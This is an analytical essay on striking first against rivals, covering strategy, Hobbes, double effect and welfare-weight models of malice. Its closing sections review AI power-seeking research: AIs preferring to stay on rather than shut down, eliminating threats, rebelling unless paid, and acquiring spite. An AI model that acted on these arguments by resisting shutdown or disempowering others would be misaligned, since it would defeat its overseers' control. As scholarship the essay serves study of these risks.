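# Destroying rivals in order to survive: when it is rational, when it is malicious and whether it can be justified

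## What is the question, and which distinctions does it need?

A first strike is any attack by one party on another that has not yet attacked it. States and people have struck first for plunder, revenge and prestige, but also to survive, because they believed a rival would destroy them if they waited. Strategists, lawyers and moral philosophers have all examined this last reason, but they have not always asked the same question about it.

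Two powers, A and B, each have weapons that could destroy the other, and neither government knows what the other intends. A's leaders want nothing that B has, but they worry that B may attack one day, and they suspect that B's leaders have the same worry about A. Should A attack?

The United States was in something like A's position in 1950. *NSC 68*, a policy paper written that year for President Truman, predicted that the Soviet Union would be capable of a massive surprise atomic attack within four or five years. It also said that Soviet secrecy let the Kremlin know more about the West than the West knew about it. The likeness to A is imperfect because American officials felt sure that the Kremlin wanted to dominate the world, though they could not tell whether or when it would attack. Some Americans wanted to go to war while the Soviet arsenal was still small. The officials considered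 this and rejected it for two quite different kinds of reasons.

### Motive, rationality, justification

The question of motive is why A strikes, the question of rationality is whether striking serves A's ends, and the question of justification is whether A may strike. Answering one does not settle the others.

Philosophers commonly distinguish motive from justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing but would not justify it even if she had been unfaithful. An act can also be justified by a reason that did not motivate it. A government might tax sugary drinks because its ministers own shares in a low-sugar brand, even though the tax is a good idea because it benefits children's health. Rationality is easier to overlook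 as a separate question, since "A had a reason to strike" can mean either that the attack was prudent or that it was right.

Motive needs one more pair of terms. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it serves another goal. If A attacks only to be safe, B's destruction is an instrumental goal. Show A's leaders a cheaper way to be just as safe and they lose their reason to attack. A ruler who wanted B destroyed as a final goal would not care about the cheaper way. (Whether only the second ruler counts as malicious depends on what malice is, which takes some care to define.)

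"Rational" here refers to instrumental rationality, which is choosing the means that best serve one's ends, whatever those ends are. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe it as the norm of practical reasoning that many philosophers have found least controversial, partly because it does not involve judging the ends themselves. They also report a standard worry that if adopting an end were enough to create a reason to pursue it, people could give themselves reasons for anything. One common reply is that instrumental rationality requires only consistency, which an agent can restore by dropping the end. Calling an attack rational in this sense therefore does not recommend it.

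When outcomes are uncertain, the usual way to make the idea exact is expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets it out, one gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. The rational act is the one with the highest total. Suppose that A cares only about surviving, which counts as 1, while being destroyed counts as 0. If A waits, there is a 0.2 chance that B attacks and destroys it. If A strikes, there is a 0.3 chance that B's remaining weapons destroy it in return. Then:

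waiting = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8; striking = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

A should wait because striking would make it less safe, even though it has some reason to be afraid. If the chance of B attacking rose above 0.3, A should strike instead.

The numbers are invented, but two features of the calculation hold generally. First, it leaves out B's dead because A gives them no weight. An agent that did give them weight could face the same probabilities and reach the opposite answer. Second, giving survival infinite value does not strengthen the case for striking, because 0.8 times infinity and 0.7 times infinity are both infinite, so A could not use expected value to choose between the options.

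Critics of expected utility also object that sensible people may care more about avoiding bad outcomes than its averaging allows. This makes no difference if A can only survive or be destroyed, because a better chance of surviving is then better on any view. It matters if A might also survive but be badly damaged.

Answering one of the three questions doesn't settle the others. In the sum above, if A struck anyway out of fear, it would be acting irrationally but without ill will. If instead B had only a one in a hundred chance of attacking, and A could strike at no risk to itself, striking would be rational for an agent that counts only its own survival, because it would raise A's chance of surviving from 0.99 to 1. But it would also mean killing a great many people to remove a one per cent danger, and few would call that justified.

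An attack can also be permissible but unwise. Even when B's bombers are on the runway and A would be within its rights to hit them, A may do better to hold back. In October 1973 Israel decided against a pre-emptive attack on Egypt because, according to *Striking First*, a 2006 study from the American research institute RAND, the political damage outweighed a considerable military advantage. And a ruler who hates B may strike gladly just as B is about to attack. His motive is ugly, but the attack may be both prudent and permissible, much like the shareholders' sugar tax.

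*NSC 68* mostly separates whether an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would be rational from whether it would be justified. It estimates that an attack would not make the Kremlin capitulate. Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia, and the free institutions of Western Europe would perish in the long war that followed. It argues separately that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and "morally corrosive". This second argument reads as both a moral claim and a forecast, because much of it predicts how Americans and Europeans would feel and how hard it would be to build a decent international order afterwards.

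Hidden intentions make justification harder to judge. Suppose A has excellent evidence that B is about to attack, strikes first, and then learns that B was only holding an exercise. Philosophers disagree about such cases. Their stock example, from Bernard Williams, is a man who orders a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol that looks just like one. Perspectivists say he has a reason to drink it, given what he reasonably believes. Objectivists say he has no reason to drink it, although drinking it would be rational. An objectivist would therefore say that A acted rationally but without justification, while a perspectivist could say that A was also justified.

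### About to attack, or dangerous later

A pre-emptive attack targets a rival believed to be about to attack, while a preventive attack targets one that is not about to attack but may become dangerous later. *Striking First* describes the pre-emptive attacker as wanting to strike first rather than second, and the preventive attacker as wanting to fight sooner rather than later. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor at Osirak and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were preventive.

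*The Use of Pre-emptive and Preventive Force in an Age of Terrorism*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, summarises the political scientist Jack Levy's finer distinction between pre-emption and prevention. Pre-emption is a tactical response to an immediate threat and targets forces that the rival already has. Prevention is a strategic response to a slow decline in the attacker's relative power, and it aims to stop the rival from developing new forces. Levy adds that a preventive attacker may gain nothing from striking first in itself, and attacks now because it is still stronger.

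The distinction matters for rationality as well as for law. The RAND study reduces the decision to two variables, how certain the rival's attack is and how much better it is to strike than to be struck. The first is the 0.2 in the sum above. It is hard to estimate for a distant threat and seldom close to 1, because much could happen to avert the attack. A threatened state can often wait and pre-empt later if things get worse. It can't wait if it is about to lose the ability to act at all, which is how some legal scholars have described Israel's position before the Osirak raid.

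Real cases do not always fit neatly into preemption or prevention. The US Defense Department reserves "preemptive" for attacks made on incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent. The RAND study treats that as too strict for most analysis, because an attack to forestall a likely but uncertain strike follows the same logic, and it places preemptive and preventive attacks on a continuum. Politicians have blurred the terms less innocently. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for strikes on threats that were not yet imminent, and Chatterjee, in *The Ethics of Preventive War*, objects that talk of "gathering threats" does little to clarify the moral issues. He notes that the bar for prevention is higher because the attacker is more likely to be mistaken about the danger, or to act on baseless fear or a false pretext.

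The officials of 1950 made the same distinction, rejecting preventive war but keeping the option of a pre-emptive one. They ruled out an attack on the Soviet Union unless a Soviet blow was already "on its way or about to be delivered", in which case they wanted American forces to strike before it landed, if possible.

### Hobbes and Thucydides on fear

The classic argument that fear can make attack reasonable comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he imagines people living with no common power over them. They are roughly equal in the sense that matters for A and B, since even the weakest can kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining with others. When two of them want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to come and take it, perhaps along with his life, and the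 invader then faces the same danger from the next one.

This leads to "diffidence", Hobbes's word for distrust. He argues that no one in that condition has a more reasonable way to secure himself than "anticipation", which means mastering other people, by force or by wiles, until no remaining power is great enough to endanger him. Hobbes lists diffidence as one of three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack for reputation, over trifles such as a word or a smile.

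A person can attack out of diffidence without any ill will. Hobbes says that some people would gladly live at ease "within modest bounds", but others enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their own safety requires, and a person who only defended himself would not last long among them. So the argument needs some people to be ambitious, or at least suspected of it. Game theory has a formal model of mutual fear, which addresses the case where both sides are modest but each fears that the other is not.

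Hobbes follows his argument for anticipation with an argument for peace. He defines war as a known readiness to fight, much as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. Life in that condition is miserable, so the first law of nature that reason discovers, in chapter 14, is to seek peace as far as there is hope of getting it. The second is to give up one's right to all things when others are willing to do the same. On his account, attack is reasonable when nobody can enforce such an agreement. He compares kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another, but grants that this posture does not bring the misery that lawless individuals suffer, which is a reason for some caution in applying his argument to states.

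Hobbes's view of justification is more radical. He holds that there is no law without a common power, and that without law "nothing can be unjust". A may therefore strike B, because A may do anything. This claim is separate from his claim about anticipation, since someone can accept that fear makes attack prudent in a lawless world and still hold that killing harmless people there is wrong.

Two thousand years earlier, the Athenian historian Thucydides had described the same fear between cities. In *History of the Peloponnesian War*, he sets aside the complaints Sparta and Athens made in public and explains why they broke their thirty years' truce. In Richard Crawley's translation, the real cause was the growth of Athenian power and Sparta's alarm at it, which "made war inevitable". In the Cambridge translation, *The War of the Peloponnesians and the Athenians*, the Athenians frightened the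 Spartans and "so forced them into war". The two translations are not quite equivalent, because an inevitable war leaves nobody a choice, whereas people often say they were forced into something when they had a choice but disliked the alternatives.

Thucydides adds that the Spartans voted for war less because of their allies' speeches than because they feared Athens would become too powerful. By the modern definition, that is a preventive motive. The Spartans were slow to go to war, and in Thucydides's account they did little for most of fifty years, until Athens began to encroach on their own alliance. Their fear had grounds and was not panic, but that does not settle whether the war was wise or just.

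### Disarming, defeating, exterminating

For an agent that wants only to survive, it matters a good deal whether it destroys a rival or subdues it, though Hobbes seems to treat the two as nearly equivalent when he writes that enemies try to "destroy or subdue" one another. A could disarm B, removing B's power to harm it and leaving B otherwise alone. It could defeat B, so that B no longer governs itself. Or it could exterminate B. Israel tried to disarm Iraq when it bombed the Osirak nuclear facility, and it did not try to conquer the country. The invasion of 2003 overthrew the Iraqi state. Both count as preventive attacks, so we can't tell from that term how much the attacker means to destroy.

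American talk of preventive war in Truman's time mixed the two aims. Time's *Background For War* describes how the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson after he offered to "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". He was proposing to disarm Russia. The same article quotes Navy Secretary Matthews, who wanted the country to consider "a war of aggression for peace", which seems to go well beyond disarmament.

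An argument from survival supports only the least destructive aim that would secure survival. Hobbes's anticipation ends when no other power is great enough to be a danger, and a disarmed rival is no longer a danger. Going beyond disarmament requires further premises, such as that B would rebuild its weapons within a few years. That worry is often realistic. The RAND study finds that major preventive attacks tend to be indecisive unless the attacker is willing to conquer, occupy and remake the other state. But this is a reason to defeat B, not to kill everyone in it. To support killing everyone, A would also have to believe that a defeated people would one day recover and want to destroy A, and that no occupation, treaty or inspection could stop them.

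A more destructive aim also raises A's 0.3 chance of being destroyed in return, because B's leaders have no reason to hold back any of their remaining weapons if they expect extermination. They may hold some back if they expect to lose their weapons but keep their country.

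## Must an agent that destroys its rivals be malicious?

An agent can destroy a rival without bearing it any ill will. Whether it does bear ill will depends on how it regards the rival's losses, and a simple formula makes this exact. Let w be the weight that A gives to B's welfare:

value to A = A's own payoff + w × B's payoff

If w is positive, A cares about B, and at w = 1 it counts B's losses as heavily as its own. If w is zero, A is indifferent to what happens to B. If w is negative, A is malevolent, meaning that it wants harm to B for its own sake and counts B's losses as gains even when they don't make A safer.

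Suppose there is a 20 per cent risk that B will attack and A will lose 100, which is an expected loss of 20. A could remove the risk by striking B, but A would lose 1 and B would lose 100. If w is the weight A gives to B's losses, striking is worth 19 − 100w to A. A could instead remove the risk by disarming B, which would leave B unharmed and be worth 20 minus whatever A loses by doing it.

| Weight on B (w) | Strike | Disarm at a cost of 0.5 | Disarm at a cost of 2 |
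|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (malevolent) | 29 | 19.5 | 18 |
| 0 (indifferent) | 19 | 19.5 | 18 |
| 0.05 (slightly caring) | 14 | 19.5 | 18 |

If disarming B means losing 0.5, the indifferent agent disarms B, because either option would make it safe and it would lose less by disarming than by striking. The malevolent agent strikes, because it counts B's loss of 100 as an extra gain of 10 for itself. If disarming means losing 2, the indifferent agent strikes and the slightly caring one disarms B.

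This suggests testing for malice by asking whether the agent would still insist on striking if a harmless option cost no more. When both options cost 1, an agent indifferent to B's welfare has no preference between them, while any malevolent agent prefers the strike. The test is reliable only if the costs are equal. An agent with a w of −0.001 would disarm B at a cost of 0.5 rather than strike at a cost of 1, because the harm is worth only 0.1 to it and the saving is worth 0.5. Outsiders can seldom run the test on a real attacker, though experimenters can come closer. A government that has destroyed its rival can nearly always say that disarmament would have cost more or worked less well, and it may be right.

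The example also shows why indifference is dangerous. When disarming would mean a loss of 2 for A, an indifferent A inflicts a loss of 100 on B to save itself 1, and it would do the same to save 0.01. When the saving is 1, a little concern for B is enough to prevent the strike, since w only has to exceed 0.01. But if A has no harmless option, it strikes whenever w is below 0.19, so it would destroy B even if it cared a tenth as much about B as about itself. B's destruction is therefore weak evidence of malice, and it does not prove that A was indifferent to B.

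### Violence without hatred

In *Evil*, the social psychologist Roy Baumeister drew on experiments and on accounts by murderers, rapists and torturers. He concluded that "pure evil", meaning brutality towards innocent people for the pleasure of it, is largely a myth. He gives separate chapters to violence as a means to an end, violence from wounded pride or revenge, violence by idealists, and the joy of hurting. Attacking a rival to stay safe fits best under means to an end, although the motives he discusses there are mostly greed, lust and ambition.

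The blog post *A look at science of evil* (2019) reports that he considers sadism the rarest of the four, and quotes his argument that the myth makes violence more likely. People who believe it see themselves as innocent victims of a sadistic enemy. They then feel entitled to do severe harm and overlook how they provoked the other side. If A's leaders think that only wickedness could make B attack, they will not notice that B might be afraid of them, or look for ways to reduce that fear.

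Baumeister, Smart and Boden, in *Dark Side of Self esteem*, reviewed research on aggression and crime and found that only a minority of human violence is rational behaviour aimed at material rewards. They trace violence most often to threatened egotism, where somebody disputes a person's very favourable view of himself. This motive is closer to what Hobbes called glory than to what he called diffidence. It's unclear how far the finding applies to governments, which usually deliberate before they attack.

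Hannah Arendt made the best-known philosophical case that people can do enormous wrong without hatred. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps. Eichmann claimed to have nothing against Jews personally, and Arendt thought he had hardly any motives beyond advancing his career. She was struck by his thoughtlessness, by which she meant that he seemed unable to see anything from another person's point of view. She called this the banality of evil.

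Arendt's portrait of Eichmann may be wrong. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, the philosopher Bettina Stangneth used interviews he gave in Argentina in the 1950s to argue that he was a committed antisemite who pretended in court to be a dull official. If so, he is a poor example of Arendt's idea, but the idea could still be true of many people who did smaller parts of the same work. Her idea also differs a little from indifference in the formula, because an indifferent A may know exactly what B stands to lose and give it no weight, whereas Arendt's Eichmann never considered what his victims stood to lose.

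### Wanting the harm itself

Some people want to harm others for its own sake. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions (a negative w in the formula). They consider a general wish to harm others rare in humans. However, the wish to punish perceived wrongdoers is found everywhere, and hostility to outsiders is common enough to have played a large part in historical genocides.

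The weight w is rarely a single number. The same person may have a positive weight for his neighbours, roughly zero for strangers and a negative one for somebody who betrayed him. It can also change over time. A might fear B at first but, after years of threats and insults, come to want B to suffer. By then, A's leaders may not know which motive is driving them. Moral beliefs can also lower w. *David Althaus's Shortform* points out that fanatics may believe it is good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers", a group that can include everyone outside their ideology.

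*What is malevolence?*, an online essay about harmful personality traits, gives some evidence of how common such wishes are, using survey answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. About 21 per cent agreed that they would take a punch if someone they disliked would then receive two. Taken literally, and assuming that a punch is equally bad for everyone, this implies that their w towards the disliked person is below −0.5, because they must want the other person to receive two punches more than they want to avoid one themselves. Nearly 17 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them.

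These answers are limited evidence because nobody actually had to take the punch. Respondents may have been joking or boasting, although the essay argues that people have more reason to hide such wishes than to exaggerate them. The questions also concern disliked individuals, so the answers are a poor guide to how people would treat a rival they fear but do not dislike.

Spite can also arise because it benefits the agent. Macé and colleagues, who discuss how AI systems might acquire it, note that a reputation for enjoying damaging fights can make others give way. Selection by relative performance may also favour spite. If only the top scorer in a contest survives, lowering everyone else's score is as good as raising one's own, which amounts to a w of −1. An agent that came to value being ahead as a final goal would count as malevolent by the formula, even if it felt no hatred. An agent that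 wanted to be ahead only to be safe would still be indifferent, and would stop caring about B's losses once they no longer made it safer.

### Are malevolent agents more dangerous?

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that keeping malevolent people out of power would be valuable on almost any moral view. They point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who caused some of the worst atrocities in history and seem to have enjoyed cruelty. Althaus and Baumann expect such leaders to make more threats and be less interested in peaceful bargaining, so that their conflicts escalate more often.

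By "malevolent" they mean people high in at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Only sadism clearly involves a negative w. They describe psychopathy and Machiavellianism as involving a lack of empathy and a readiness to use people, which look more like indifference. This makes their evidence hard to apply here. For example, they cite a study in which people who used threats and other hard tactics at work scored higher on the three traits other than sadism, which is evidence about ruthlessness, if anything. They also admit that historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm, and that instability or ideology may explain the atrocities better.

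The formula gives a more direct reason to fear malevolence. Lowering w never makes striking less attractive, so a malevolent agent strikes whenever an indifferent one in the same position would, and in other cases as well. With a w of −0.1, it would strike even if B were harmless, because it would lose 1 by striking and gain 10 from B's destruction. A sadistic agent might also keep B alive to torment it, which an indifferent agent has no reason to do.

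On paper, a rival can buy off a malevolent agent as well as an indifferent one, but it has to pay more. Suppose that A would lose 2 by disarming, so that an indifferent A would rather strike. B can change A's mind by paying it anything more than 1, which is far less than the 100 that B would lose in a strike. If A's w is −0.1, striking beats disarming by 11, and each unit that B pays is worth 1.1 to A, because A also likes to see B lose it. B therefore has to pay more than 10. That threshold rises to 50.5 at a w of −1 and to 91 at −10, but it never reaches 100, so there is always some payment that both would prefer to a strike.

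Once B has paid and disarmed, an indifferent A would lose 1 by striking, but a malevolent A would still gain 9. B could trust a deal with a malevolent A only if something other than A's own interest held A to it, so the claim that B cannot buy off a malevolent agent is roughly right.

An indifferent agent can't always be bought off. If A could strike and take everything B owns, B would have little left to offer. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes a similar limit for AI systems that want resources but dislike risk. Roughly, these systems would cooperate if they thought they were more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in a rebellion. Systems powerful enough to be nearly certain of winning would not meet that condition.

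An agent is therefore more dangerous if it is malevolent, other things being equal. But B may well have more to fear from indifference if general spite is as rare as Macé and colleagues think and indifference to distant strangers is as common as it seems.

### Does the absence of malice lessen the wrong?

B's people lose the same thing whether or not A hates them, and an attack can be permissible even when its motive is ugly. But A's intentions may still matter morally. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) observes that nearly everyone thinks it wrong to cause harm as an end in itself, except perhaps to people who deserve it. That judgement applies to a malevolent attack but not to an indifferent one. An indifferent attack may still use harm as a means, though, and philosophers disagree about how bad that is.

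The doctrine of double effect is the traditional answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The good must also be large enough to justify the harm. In the usual example, a tactical bomber destroys a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die, while a terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to frighten their government into surrender. Defenders of the doctrine hold that only the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly.

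On this view, much depends on how A makes itself safe. If A bombs B's missiles and the blast kills people in the next town, their deaths are a side effect. If A exterminates B's people so they can never rebuild, their deaths are the means to its safety, and A intends them even if it takes no pleasure in them. The encyclopedia also lists a case close to pre-emption. Under the doctrine, a person may ward off an attacker with a blow he knows will be fatal, but he may not kill someone who is only plotting to kill him, because that killing is intentional.

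The doctrine also requires more than an absence of malice. Under plausible versions, agents must look for less harmful options, and the political theorist Michael Walzer argues that they must accept some extra risk or loss to reduce the harm. An indifferent A that strikes B to save 1 fails this requirement, even if every death is a side effect.

Critics reply that it is too easy to redescribe a means as a side effect. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that the terror bomber strictly needs civilians only to look dead until the war is over. By the same reasoning, A could say that it intended only to stop B's people from ever rebuilding their weapons, and that their deaths were a side effect. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote Philippa Foot's mockery of this kind of excuse. She imagined trapped cave explorers who use dynamite on a fat man blocking the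 exit and then explain that they only wanted to blow him into small pieces. The excuse seems to fail because his death is too close to what they intended, but there is no agreed test for how close is too close.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid the problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves its purpose and also harms them. The terror bomber does, since he means his bombs to hit the civilians, whether or not he strictly needs them dead. Quinn thought such acts are harder to justify because they treat the victim as available for the agent's purposes. Fischer and colleagues object that his definition covers too much. In one of their examples, Jack lies to Sam to get him out of the library, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the road. The definition covers Jack because he used Sam and Sam died, even though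 Jack did nothing like terror bombing.

Quinn also distinguished two kinds of deliberate harm. In opportunistic harm, the agent takes advantage of the victim's presence, as a terror bomber does when he kills civilians to frighten the government. In eliminative harm, the agent removes an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents. Quinn suggested that opportunistic killing might be harder to justify than eliminative killing.

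A strike for survival is usually eliminative, meaning that A's plan would work just as well if B had never existed, and A would not need to strike. A malevolent attacker has a use for its victim, so it would lose something if B vanished. If Quinn is right, killing from fear could be somewhat less wrong than killing from malice.

But eliminative killing can be plainly wrong. Suppose that you are running from a murderer and a bystander is blocking the only bridge. You may not push him off, although he is purely an obstacle. One reply is that pushing him would actually be opportunistic, because he has a claim to the spot where he is standing and you would be taking it from him. If that is correct, a good deal of eliminative killing is also opportunistic, including an attack on people just because they live where A wants nobody to live. B's leaders differ from the bystander if they are responsible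 for a wrongful threat, since they may then have lost their right not to be attacked.

### Motive and intent in the law of genocide

Criminal law draws a similar line between what someone is trying to do and why. Goran Jelisić confessed to twelve murders in and around the Bosnian town of Brčko in May 1992. IWPR's *Jelisic Appeal Judgement* recounts that his judges acquitted him of genocide halfway through the trial. They thought he had killed at random and that prosecutors had not proved an intent to destroy a group.

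In 2001, appeal judges at the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, said that genocidal intent requires the killer to seek to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". They added that his personal motive is a separate matter, since he may want money, political advantage or power and still intend to destroy the group. They found that the trial judges had assessed the evidence by the wrong standard. But according to the tribunal's press release, *Jelisic case* (2001), a majority decided against sending the case back, and Jelisic's 40-year sentence for his other crimes stood.

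Fear is not on the judges' list of motives, but it seems to belong there. A government that set out to exterminate a people because it feared them would be trying to preserve itself, but it would still intend to destroy the group. It might answer that it was attacking a military threat and not a people "as such", which would be a serious defence of a strike on missile bases but a poor one of a plan to kill the group's children as well.

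### Indifference as a vice

An agent can bear its victims no malice and still deserve severe blame. McMahan describes a nephew who hopes to inherit his rich uncle's fortune and sends him out in a storm to close the car windows, hoping that lightning will strike him, and it does. The nephew need not hate his uncle, and would presumably be just as happy to get the money some other way. But he gave his uncle's life no weight against the money, and most people would think that contemptible.

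Many American states similarly count a killing without intent as murder if the killer acted with extreme indifference to human life, for instance by firing into a crowded room. *What is malevolence?* goes further and defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue others' well-being or to fail to value it, which includes indifference.

Even if indifference and malevolence are both grave vices, there are good reasons to distinguish them, because they call for different precautions and involve different attitudes to the victim. An easier harmless option will stop an indifferent agent but may not stop a malevolent one. A malevolent agent also has to pay attention to how its victim fares, which the formula misses by treating malice as just a lower number on the same scale. *What is malevolence?* cites experimental evidence that sadistic people want the other person to really suffer, not just appear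 to. An indifferent agent needs to know only that B is a danger and how hard B would be to remove.

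## Does almost every goal give a reason to remove rivals?

An agent that is indifferent to its rivals may still have a reason to remove them. Most goals are easier to reach if the agent exists, has resources and is not obstructed. A rival can destroy the agent, take its resources or obstruct it. So most goals give the agent some reason to weaken its rivals, whether it wants to spread a religion, cure a disease or just be left alone.

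The reason to remove a rival may be very small if the rival could do harm but almost certainly won't. Disarming the rival may also be enough. Some goals require a rival, such as a chess player's goal of beating the world champion.

Other agents can also protect the agent, trade with it and teach it things, which helps with most goals. So most goals give some reason to keep rivals as well as some reason to remove them, and the argument doesn't establish which is stronger.

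### Instrumental convergence

The modern form of the argument comes from writing about artificial intelligence. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would try to protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, even if their goals seemed harmless, unless designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into two general theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal could go with almost any degree of intelligence. If it is true, we can't assume that a very intelligent agent would care about its rivals. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not how common each would be.

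Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to share some instrumental goals, such as survival and gathering resources, because these help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He later applied the idea to rivals, claiming that even a machine whose only final goal was to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to gather unlimited resources and "if possible, to eliminate potential threats" (quoted in Gallow, *Instrumental Divergence*).

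In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects that such arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal. He argues that neither of two existing kinds of account, one based on probability and one on fit, supports the dangerous conclusion. Whether destroying B promotes A's survival, for example, can depend on what we compare it with. The attack might raise A's chance of surviving compared with doing nothing, but lower it compared with signing a treaty.

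### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave a mathematical version of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied agents that move between a finite number of states. In each state, an agent receives a reward set by its reward function. An optimal policy is a plan that gets the agent as much reward as possible. They asked which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions an agent might have.

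A small decision tree shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads permanently to outcome S, or stay on and choose one of three lasting outcomes, X, Y and Z. If we know nothing about its goals, we can treat every ranking of the four outcomes as equally likely. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 rankings, and each outcome comes first in 6 of them.

| Best outcome | Number of rankings | Best first move |
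|---|---|---|
| S | 6 | Shut down |
| X | 6 | Stay on |
| Y | 6 | Stay on |
| Z | 6 | Stay on |

Staying on is therefore best under 18 rankings and shutting down under 6. If staying on could lead to 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be best under 99 per cent of rankings.

The general proof works by swapping outcomes. Swapping S with X in any ranking that has S at the top produces a ranking that favours staying on. No two rankings become the same one after the swap, so at least as many rankings favour staying on as favour shutting down. Turner and colleagues apply this argument to numerical rewards and allow for chance. Their main theorem shows that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of a second, separate set, the first set is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second.

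They also define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible goals:

power of s = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V − R)

R is the reward in state s, V is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. Subtracting R leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The state where the agent can choose between X, Y and Z has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

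Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts hunt the player. Most reward functions favour staying alive in the game, even though most of them look nothing like its usual score. This holds for an agent that cares about its long-run average reward, but one that cared only about the next moment would have no such reason to keep its options open.

Few real agents follow optimal policies, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

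### From survival to destroying others

None of this shows that destroying others is the best way to keep options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents, but say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why this happens.

Keeping options open can even be a reason to spare a rival. Turner and colleagues suggest that an optimal robot will usually avoid breaking a vase straight away, because it can't undo the damage. Destroying B is also irreversible. Suppose A can either destroy B now or wait and then choose between trading with B, living apart from it and destroying it after all. If destroying B later is as good as destroying it now, waiting is at least as good under all six possible rankings of the three outcomes, and strictly better under the four that don't rank destroying B first.

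Unlike a vase, a rival can attack. If B is certain to destroy A unless A strikes first, waiting leads only to A's destruction, while striking leaves A's other options open, so the same counting favours striking. The count therefore depends on what B would do, which we can't learn from the theorem.

The theorem's conclusion also depends on what counts as one outcome. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it gives up the way of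 counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

His objection also applies to rivals. We could describe a world without B as one outcome or as a thousand, depending on how finely we distinguish between the things A might do with B's land. The count is informative only if the outcomes differ in ways that matter to the agent.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, avoids some of these problems by comparing the probabilities that an agent can bring about. On his simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, and some more. Survival then normally counts as an increase in power, because a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by choosing to do nothing, and it also has other options. An agent with randomly generated goals that breaks ties at random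 is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

But one agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without having to disempower the others. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves open when disempowering others is a convergent goal. Thorstad also reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce an AI system's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

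### A reason is not yet a choice

Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. Similarly, A might be better off without B but still be foolish to try to remove B.

He also tests what agents with randomly chosen desires would choose. In a one-off choice between two acts, they are just as likely to favour either, so they have no general bias towards striking rather than holding back. He does find three weaker tendencies, which are to leave less to chance, to keep their present desires and to choose acts that give them more choices later.

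The tendency to leave less to chance could support removing an unpredictable rival, but only if the attack is more predictable than the rival, and wars often aren't. The tendency is also modest. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, the agent chooses the act that leaves least to chance about 38 per cent of the time and the one that leaves most to chance about 29 per cent.

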